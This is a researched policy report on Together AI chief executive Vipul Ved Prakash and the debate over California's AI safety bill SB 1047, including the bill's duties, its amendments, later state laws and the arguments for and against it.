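# Vipul Ved Prakash and the opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047

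## Prakash, Together AI and what they have said about AI regulation

Vipul Ved Prakash is a software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Together AI and is its chief executive. The San Francisco company runs openly available AI models for paying customers and rents out the computers needed to train them. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Many people who build or sell open models opposed it. There is little public evidence that Prakash was among them, although he runs the kind of business they wanted to protect. The evidence is mainly that Together AI belonged to a group that opposed the bill and that one of its employees signed an open letter.

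### Career

Prakash grew up in New Delhi and became known in the early 2000s for Vipul's Razor, an open-source spam filter. When users reported junk mail, the software shared a signature of each message so that other users' filters could block it. In 2001 he and Jordan Ritter, a co-founder of the music-sharing service Napster, started Cloudmark to sell a commercial version. In 2007 he founded Topsy, a search engine for social media, which Apple bought in 2013. The dates come from the Milken Institute's *Vipul Ved Prakash*, a biography he supplied.

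He spent the following years working on search at Apple. In *Building an open AI company*, an early 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he recalled that his team there wrote a neural question-answering program in a week and that it beat a far more complicated conventional system. He started Together AI in June 2022 with Ce Zhang, its chief technology officer, and the Stanford researchers Percy Liang and Chris Ré. Prakash and Ré thought that data was no great barrier to building large models, since developers train them on a subset of the web. They saw money as the hard part, so the company's first idea was to cut the cost by training models on cheaper chips scattered around the internet.

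In 2023 the company released RedPajama, a dataset for training language models. Meta had just published its LLaMA model with a paper that described the training data in detail, but had not released the data. Zhang told Latent Space that the team followed Meta's recipe as closely as it could and released the result for anyone to use. A second version had 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and came with about 40 precomputed quality scores, which people could use to filter the text for their own purposes. Releasing a dataset goes further than publishing a finished model, because someone with the data and enough computing power can train a new model from scratch.

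Together AI's founders publish their research ideas and much of their code, but in early 2024 they were keeping parts of the software that runs models private because having the best version gave them an edge over competitors. Prakash had built Cloudmark in a similar way, with a commercial product around an open project.

### What Together AI sells

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, learned during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets customers send requests to the model. When a developer publishes the file, as with an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it.

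Few businesses own the hardware to run a large model, so Together AI runs open-weight models for them, a service the industry calls inference. The customer sends in text, the model produces an answer, and Together AI charges for the tokens processed. Usually another company has already paid to train the model, and Together AI competes by running it quickly and cheaply.

Customers also pay for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change its behaviour. A business might use its own records to make a general model better at a specific task. Fine-tuning was common by early 2024. The founders told Latent Space that the five most-used models on their inference service were probably all fine-tuned versions of open models.

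Together AI also rents out clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, which customers use to fine-tune models or train them from scratch. At the time of the podcast, it had between 7,000 and 8,000 GPUs and more than 20 large model-building projects under way. Training used more of its capacity than inference.

"Hosting" can mean running a model for a customer or renting them the machines. The difference matters for SB 1047, which had one set of duties for developers of very large models and another for operators of computing clusters.

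### SB 1047 in brief

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in early 2024. He aimed to prevent the gravest harms that very large AI models might cause. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser and a critic of the bill, called those harms theoretical so far. The bill placed safety duties on developers of covered models, meaning those above set thresholds of computing power and training cost. The legislature passed it on 29 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Newsom then convened experts to advise on guardrails for AI, according to a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office.

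### What Prakash has said

A search found no statement by Prakash that names SB 1047. He may still have posted about it on X, or Together AI may have mentioned it on its blog, since both are likely places for a founder to mention a bill in passing.

Prakash's long interviews are mostly about subjects other than regulation. The Latent Space episode has chapters on the company's origins, its datasets, the supply of GPUs, benchmarks and new model designs, but none on regulation. This may be because Wiener was introducing the bill at about the same time. The conversation came closest to public policy when one of the founders, discussing training data, suggested that a marketplace could give creators a fairer share of the value that AI companies take from their work. The published summary of another podcast, Ask More of AI's *Reinventing Cloud Compute for GPUs*, lists "ethical implications" among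 the topics he discussed, but not legislation.

Prakash made his case for open weights in an interview at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, which SiliconANGLE published as *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026). He said Together AI's customers find closed models between six and 60 times as expensive as open ones, a gap that hardly matters in a demonstration but becomes important once a company runs AI all day. He also argued that open weights give a business more control, because it can run a model in whatever computing environment it chooses, under its own security and compliance rules, and decide where its data stays. It can also switch models at little cost, and if it adapts a model to its own data, it owns the result.

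He also said the company's volume had grown to more than 400 trillion tokens a month from 30 billion nine months earlier, a rise of more than 13,000-fold. The starting figure looks oddly low for a company that already had thousands of GPUs in early 2024, so the growth rate deserves more caution than the current volume.

In all of this, Prakash was explaining to businesses why they should buy, and he did not discuss regulation in the published interview. Someone else could easily use his points to argue that a law that made developers afraid to release weights would deprive customers of the savings and the control. But a person can believe everything he said about cost and still favour safety duties for the few developers who train the largest models.

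Prakash has a direct financial interest in the matter because, as co-founder and chief executive of Together AI, he stands to gain when businesses move from closed models to open ones. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* that the company had just raised that amount at a valuation of $8.3 billion. Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of the Saudi state oil company, led the round. Together AI was also a "Diamond Sponsor" of the summit, by its own account (Together AI, 2026).

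The control argument also has a weakness. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers of a leak of some of the prompts they had sent to its shared inference service in June and July 2026, the weeks before and after the interview. A business has the control that Prakash described if it downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. Customers who send their prompts to Together AI are still trusting an outside company with their data, though they can take the same model to a competitor if they are unhappy.

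Stronger remarks attributed to Prakash circulate second-hand. Buteau's *Lessons from Vipul Ved Prakash* includes a quotation, credited to Forbes India, in which he calls it "a huge risk" if one or two companies control the best models. That would fit what he told Latent Space about wanting independent, user-owned AI, but Buteau's collection is not reliable enough to confirm that he said it. The collection also ascribes to Prakash the idea that code is speech and AI weights are the new code, but the article it cites for this contains nothing about AI weights.

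Prakash considers himself a cypherpunk, one of the programmers who saw strong encryption as a defence of personal freedom. He once wrote the RSA encryption algorithm as a dolphin-shaped block of code, which a retailer sold on T-shirts as a protest against export controls on cryptography. Anyone who wanted to link him to the campaign against SB 1047 could cite this history. It is reasonable to guess from it that he is wary of governments restricting software, but the protest was about a different technology and a different law.

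Percy Liang, one of Prakash's co-founders, said on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z that some decisions about AI regulation rest on "speculation and uncertainty" because the evidence does not exist yet. Opponents of SB 1047 made similar complaints, but Prakash may not share Liang's view.

### What the company has joined and signed

Together AI was a founding member of the AI Alliance, the group that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI development. This membership is the company's closest tie to the organised opposition to SB 1047. The Alliance raised concerns about the bill in May 2024 and repeated them in a statement on behalf of "members of the AI Alliance" while Newsom was considering a veto. Its main objection in that statement was to the burden on open-source developers.

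That statement was the association's, not Together AI's own. The company joined before Wiener had introduced the bill, so its decision to join cannot have been a judgment of the bill. An association with dozens of members can also take a position that some of them care little about or would have put differently. Together AI's membership does show that it had allied itself with companies that wanted open models to flourish, and that it lent its name to a group that later campaigned on that issue.

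Together AI had another chance to state its views in February 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about the benefits and risks of open weights. The NTIA counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the total as 362 and summarises about thirty of them. These include comments from the AI Alliance and twelve companies, including Databricks and Hugging Face, which also depend on open models, but none from Together AI. The company may still have filed one, since the summary leaves out most of the comments. In July 2024 the agency recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them (NTIA, 2024).

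Together AI did take a public position on policy in the summer of 2026, when it signed a statement calling on policymakers to promote open-weight models. A coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft issued the statement on 24 July (Fortune, 2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the text and the list of signatories.

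The signatories make the same points about cost and control that Prakash had made in Paris that month, and add arguments about competition and national leadership. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, and that more outside researchers will find more flaws. They ask for protections against demonstrated harms and urge policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

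That last request is the closest thing to a Together AI position on regulation, but the letter has no definition of "premature". Its signatories reject a ban on open weights. SB 1047 contained no outright ban, though, and the two sides disputed whether its duties would have worked like one. A company could therefore have signed the letter in 2026 whatever it had thought of the bill in 2024.

Each signature is also less informative because the coalition is so broad. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed. Some signatories have clear commercial motives. The State of AI observed that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies fine-tune and run their own models. Together AI rents those chips out, so it gains in the same way.

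### The 2024 veto letter

Only one document, *Open Letter*, links Together AI's name to SB 1047 itself. *Open Letter* is a short appeal for a veto on the grounds that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Opponents collected signatures for it in September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, and anyone could sign through a web form. Neither Prakash nor any of his co-founders is among the 228 signatories.

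The list of signatories includes one Together AI employee. In a comment beside the signature, this person said they were not dogmatic about such questions but called the bill "quite premature", because nobody yet knew the right safety standards, which would probably differ between applications. The objection is considered and milder than most of the surrounding comments. The entry gives the company's name but no job title, and nothing suggests the employee was speaking for anyone else.

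Prakash's absence from the list is hard to interpret. Leaders of other companies that release open models, including the chief executives of Black Forest Labs and Nous Research, signed under their own titles, so he could easily have opposed the bill publicly by doing the same. But Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, are not on the list either, and both worked to defeat the bill.

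## What SB 1047 would have required of open-weight developers and hosting providers

SB 1047 placed nearly all of its duties on companies that trained very large models. Operators of very large computing clusters had a few separate duties, and companies that only ran another developer's model had no direct duties. Together AI's obligations therefore depended largely on the size of its clusters.

### Which models the bill covered

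The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to Newsom defined a covered model as one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and used computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing figure. Only the legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

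No leading model of the time reached the bill's computing threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, put the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of it. A common rule of thumb estimates training FLOPs as six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, among the largest open-weight models of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs, a little over a third of the threshold.

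A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, at a cost of more than $10 million, would also have become a developer. The result would have been a new covered model, and the company would have taken on all of a developer's duties.

Very few customers would have come near that threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters would have had to be trained on about 41 trillion tokens to count as covered. By the same rule of thumb, each further token of training takes about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOPs, so reaching 3 × 10^25 would have taken about 12 trillion more tokens. The committee's analysis cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 60 million times too few to reach the threshold. A business training the model on a billion tokens of its own documents would still have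 been short by a factor of about 12,000.

The $10 million floor protected customers against later changes. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that no agency could lower it. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, rented for $2.50 an hour and ran at 40 per cent of its peak speed, $10 million would buy about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs, still enough to train the same model on more than 2 trillion tokens. Calvin added that a company had to spend the whole threshold amount itself, so fine-tuning that others had done before it downloaded the model could not make it a developer.

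### What the developer had to do

The duties began before training. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test the model and account for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request. It also had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant promptly halting training, the model and any derivatives under its control.

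Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

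The bill would have required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. Courts could have considered the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* pointed out that AI developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, so the bill largely spelled out what that meant for the biggest models. This answers the worry about a new liability standard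 well, but negligence law mostly applies after someone has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have required tests and paperwork from every covered developer and forbidden some releases in advance.

From January 2026, the bill would also have required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General.

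The Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model that barely met the cost threshold, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also seek damages or a court order.

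### Why released weights are the hard case

A developer cannot recall published weights, or monitor or fix the copies on other people's machines. SB 1047 partly addressed this. Its shutdown duty did not extend to downloaded copies, and its cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

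Other duties had no such limit. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy held by anyone, or a copy combined with other software. The developer would have had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and take reasonable care to stop them causing critical harm. It would also have had to consider what would happen if someone removed the model's safeguards. An open-weight developer would have had to do all of this before release, because it could not correct mistakes afterward.

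The high fine-tuning threshold made this harder. It exempted nearly everyone who fine-tuned a model, which left the original developer responsible for the resulting models. The committee's analysis noted that the developer would have to vouch for a model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to almost a third as much computing power as the original training, and expressed doubt that this was possible. It compared the 200,000 tokens that can begin to change a model's behaviour with the 13 trillion that, according to a leak, OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.

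The final text limited developers' exposure by excluding harms that their work had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have broken its duty of care just because someone misused its model.

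The final definition of a derivative also left an odd gap, because it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, someone who spent $1,000 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards would have produced neither a covered model nor, on the basis of that fine-tuning, a derivative. A court might have rejected that reading, since the bill called for a liberal interpretation of its terms. Any harm from the modified copy might also have counted as harm that the original model had materially enabled.

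### What the amendments changed

The bill changed a good deal between spring and August 2024, so a criticism that was fair in April could be out of date by September. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March version, which had no cost test and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs. That version could have covered much cheaper models as training methods improved. By early June the bill included the $100 million test.

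The table shows the main changes after that, based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Calvin's overview and the final text.

| | Before the June amendments | After the June amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives on machines held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some open licences | Training, the covered model, and derivatives under the developer's control | As in June, but the covered model too only where the developer controlled it |
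| Derivatives | Exempt from most duties; a copy became a separate model once fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computing | Original developer responsible for derivatives; fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs | $10 million floor added |
| Proof of compliance | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
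| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board | No division; the agency kept its main tasks, under a nine-member board |
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

Some of the changes made the bill stricter. Until June, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having any. The Assembly committee removed that exemption, partly because developers had to certify this before the model existed. The committee also required outside audits from 2028, which the final bill moved up to 2026.

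The old rule on derivatives also had a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was exempt. Closing the loophole meant making developers responsible for derivatives, which caused much of the difficulty for open weights.

### Renting out a cluster

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. But the bill did not specify a precision. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 would have been enough. At Nvidia's highest advertised speed, which assumes the chip can skip many of the calculations,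 the cluster would have needed only about 25,000.

In early 2024, Together AI did not operate a computing cluster as the bill defined one. Even if all of its 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs had been H100s on a single network, they would have reached about 8 per cent of the bill's threshold at 16-bit precision, and about a third of it by the measure least favourable to the company. A customer who rented all of them and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed would have needed about a year to train a covered model.

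A growing rental company could plausibly have crossed the threshold for computing clusters within a few years. The state agency could update the computing thresholds for covered models, but it could not raise the one for clusters. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, is about two and a half times as fast as the previous one at 16-bit precision, so around 40,000 Blackwell chips would have been enough to reach the cluster threshold.

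An operator above the threshold had duties when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. It had to:

- record who the customer was, how they were paying and what they wanted the cluster for;
- assess whether they intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks before each use if they kept coming back;
- log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when;
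- keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any machines that the customer was using to train or run models.

A company that rents out computing power already collects much of this information to bill customers. Judging a customer's intentions was a less routine duty. The bill also required operators to be able to cut off computing but did not specify when they had to do so. Operators would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations.

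Earlier versions of the bill would have interfered more with the business. Until August, the bill required cluster operators to publish a uniform price schedule, although they could give discounts to public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. For a company that negotiates large contracts one at a time, publishing prices might have been a bigger nuisance than identifying its customers. Calvin said the rule was removed because of feedback from startups and larger companies. The March version also required operators to assess whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model. The June amendments changed "deploy" to "train", so operators would not have had to assess customers who only wanted to run one.

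### Running someone else's model

The bill defined a developer as whoever initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A company that only downloaded an open-weight model and ran it for customers was not a developer, so it would not have had to test the model, hire an auditor or report incidents. The blogger thezvi likewise concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the bill would not have applied to anyone who stayed below the training and fine-tuning thresholds and did not rent out a very large computing cluster.

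An earlier draft of SB 1047 explicitly excluded machine-learning platforms, AI infrastructure platforms and computing clusters from the definition of a developer. The Assembly committee removed this list in June because a company such as OpenAI might have bought a cluster, trained its own model there and claimed the exemption. The new definition still left hosting providers outside the developer's duties.

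The final text also gave hosting providers some protection. It would have barred developers from using a contract to shift their liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to their products. An open-weight developer therefore could not have released a covered model under a licence that made hosting providers pay for the developer's violations.

A hosting provider could still have been affected through its contracts. If the developer of a covered model hired a company to run it, the developer would have needed a way to shut the model down there, and would presumably have written that into the agreement. The bill never defined "control", so it was unclear how much say a developer needed over a copy on someone else's machines before the shutdown duty applied. The whistleblower rules would also have applied to a developer's contractors. None of this would have affected a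 company that only downloaded published weights.

Such a company still faced the indirect risk that developers would release fewer large models. This risk was not immediate in 2024, because the leading open-weight models were well below the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and hosting providers could have kept running them. It would have grown as new models passed the threshold and their developers had to decide whether the weights were safe to publish.

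### Later California law

In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law keeps the 10^26 threshold but has no training-cost test. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers of models above the threshold must publish only a basic transparency report when they release one. Both groups must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

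SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability, ban risky releases or set rules for cluster operators. It does cover open weights, because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, which triggers the reporting requirement. As under SB 1047, a company that only runs someone else's model is not a developer. The legislature dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 before passing it. In 2026 the state passed two other bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create an officially recognised framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

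AB 853, also from 2025, regulates hosting directly, but it concerns labelling rather than catastrophic risk. It defines a hosting platform as a website or application that lets Californians download a generative AI system's source code or weights, according to the National Law Review. From 1 January 2027, such a platform may not knowingly offer a system that does not put the required hidden labels in the images, video or audio it produces, though text is exempt. The penalty under the act is $5,000 per violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

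This definition fits a download site such as Hugging Face much better than a company that keeps the weights on its own machines and sends customers the output, so Together AI's inference service would seem to fall outside it. If Together AI also lets Californians download an image model, including one they have fine-tuned on its machines, the rule could apply to that part of the business.

SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, broadened the labelling rules, which had applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that they now apply to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A download site may therefore have to consider small developers' image models as well as the largest companies'. The draft before the Assembly in August kept AB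 853's hosting rule, but a platform would need to check whether the version Newsom signed also does.

SB 1000 could also affect a company that runs an image model under licence. If the developer learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the model so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop offering it. The developer does not have to look for violations, and often will not know who has a copy of freely downloadable weights. The law requires labels that are permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, but anyone who has the weights may be able to alter the model so that it stops adding them.

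## The coalition against the bill, its supporters' replies and the veto

The opponents of SB 1047 included investors, startups, non-profits, large AI companies and members of Congress. Some wanted Newsom to veto the bill, while others asked Wiener to rewrite it. Most used the term "open source" where this report uses "open-weight".

### Who opposed the bill

The AI Alliance made the objection closest to Together AI's business. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, it argued in an open letter that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, since they have little control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. In September it added that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary ones.

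On 21 June, Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed Airbnb and DoorDash, published a letter signed by more than 140 AI founders. Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Y Combinator's head of policy called the founders the voice of "Little Tech". Wiener answered on 1 July. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, replied on 2 August with a long legal critique.

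Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) took a friendlier tone. EleutherAI is a non-profit that releases open models. On 8 August, the three organisations supported the bill's aims and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. They asked for "significant changes" but did not ask legislators to reject the bill, whereas the signatories of the September veto letter wanted it stopped.

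Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). After the bill passed, Meta complained in a statement printed by CalMatters (2024) that the bill broke with California's tradition of fostering open-source innovation. OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, wanted Congress to regulate AI instead. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi also publicly opposed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported.

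### Liability for other people's changes

Y Combinator argued that the people who misuse a model, not its developer, should answer for the harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it. The comparison is weak, because the final bill excluded harms that a model had not caused or materially enabled, and a kidnapper can write a note without a word processor. The three groups argued more persuasively that a developer would have had to choose tests that gave reasonable assurance about modified versions it had never seen.

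Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that injured people could already sue the developer of any model under ordinary negligence law. He wrote that SB 1047 was narrower because only the Attorney General could sue under it, and only after a catastrophe. The claim that a catastrophe had to come first was wrong in July. As Brookings explained, until the August amendments the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Even under the final bill, the Attorney General could ask for a court order in advance.

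Andreessen Horowitz countered that existing liability was limited, because contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims. But the rule it quoted concerns purely financial losses, so it would do little to stop a lawsuit by a stranger injured in an attack.

The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance", which the three open-source groups had called open-ended, with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. They did not free developers from responsibility for what others did with their models. Wiener said in September that a developer would not be responsible if someone changed an open model into effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out that this was true only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or more.

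### Open releases

Y Combinator's founders also warned that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", as ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported. Wiener answered that the requirement had only ever applied to models under the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill in June to make this clear. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the June amendment applied this limit to derivatives of a covered model but not to the covered model itself. Brookings accused opponents of misrepresenting other parts of the bill, but agreed that this wording was confusing. Legislators settled the matter in August by extending the limit to the covered model.

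The remaining worry was that developers would stop publishing weights for fear of being sued. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model was unreasonable. After the amendments, a business coalition that included CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still said in a letter of 23 August that the liability risk would prevent developers from opening large models. A group of policy organisations conceded in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but they expected it to gradually phase out open models near the frontier.

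An Nvidia researcher who signed the *Open Letter* said that people who work with open models depend on large organisations to train them first, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to release the weights.

Brookings repeated that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law. The bill was also meant to discourage the release of models that could help someone cause mass casualties. The main disagreement was over how many safe models developers would have withheld out of caution, and neither side had good evidence on this.

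Wiener also pointed to a new advisory council on open source and a reserved seat for the open-source community on the regulator's board. Andreessen Horowitz thought the council's guidelines could only add to the burden, because courts might use them to judge what was reasonable.

### Startups

The most alarming claim in Y Combinator's letter was that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener correctly replied that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not count. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that executives would be swearing to guesses about the size of uncertain risks, and that their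 lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty.

Wiener's main answer to the startups was that the bill did not cover them, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called that threshold "largely meaningless" and noted that several of its portfolio companies had raised more than $100 million. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for training one model, and a company that raises $100 million rarely spends all of it on a single training run.

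The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOPs as a sign of how quickly the law's coverage would grow. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model already covered, and the three models' developers had trained them from scratch.

When Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, that was literally true, but 3 × 10^25 FLOPs would have cost about $50 million at the chip prices assumed earlier. Legislators added the $10 million minimum two weeks later.

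This left the indirect complaint that startups would have fewer open models to build on. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California members of Congress who still opposed the bill after the amendments, added that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators and protect their own position.

### Regulating models or their uses

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that safety is a property of applications, so the law should regulate the products people make from AI models. He compared the models to electric motors, arguing that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by looking only at its motor, or build a motor that is impossible to misuse.

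Ng acknowledged that there was no known way to stop people fine-tuning away an open model's safeguards. This makes it harder to say what a careful developer should do, but it also weakens the case for regulating only uses, because someone planning an attack will ignore rules about use, and by then the weights are public. thezvi argued similarly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody could enforce such restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

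Andreessen Horowitz thought existing law was enough, since it is already a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls might work well against biological weapons but less well against cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer.

The two representatives also objected that researchers had not yet developed reliable tests and standards for AI safety, so there was too little evidence for such a restrictive law. The AI company Anthropic (2024) agreed that the field was immature, but thought that requiring companies to write their own safety plans, and considering the quality of those plans after an accident, would push them to do the missing research.

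No amendment could have satisfied people who objected to regulating models at all.

### Companies leaving California

Y Combinator's founders said companies outside California would escape the bill, which would encourage others to leave the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. He wrote that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law, and that San Francisco had remained the centre of the technology business.

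Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill never mentioned doing business in California, and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. If so, legislators could have fixed the problem by adding a sentence. The firm also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states. That argument is in tension with the claim that developers could avoid the bill by moving, although lawyers often make conflicting arguments in case one fails.

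As evidence, the firm noted that Apple and Meta had withheld AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Companies do sometimes keep products out of strictly regulated markets, but for the many based in California, doing so there would have meant giving up customers in their home state. The founder of Nous Research wrote beside his signature on the veto letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of the state. If Wiener's reading was right, the move would not have changed the company's legal position.

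Lofgren and Eshoo raised the related problem that a developer could publish weights in another state and Californians could download them. That would be a serious gap in the bill's coverage of developers with no business in California, including many foreign ones, but it would matter much less for the large American companies that sell there.

### Who supported the bill

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers, endorsed SB 1047. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also listed as supporters more than 70 academics, several unions and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies. The list included the startups Imbue,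 Magic and Notion, so "Little Tech" did not unanimously oppose the bill.

The employees' support deserves particular weight because they knew the work that the bill would regulate, and some disagreed with their employers about it. The sponsors' claim that 77 per cent of voters backed the bill deserves less weight, since the poll was conducted for the Center for AI Safety.

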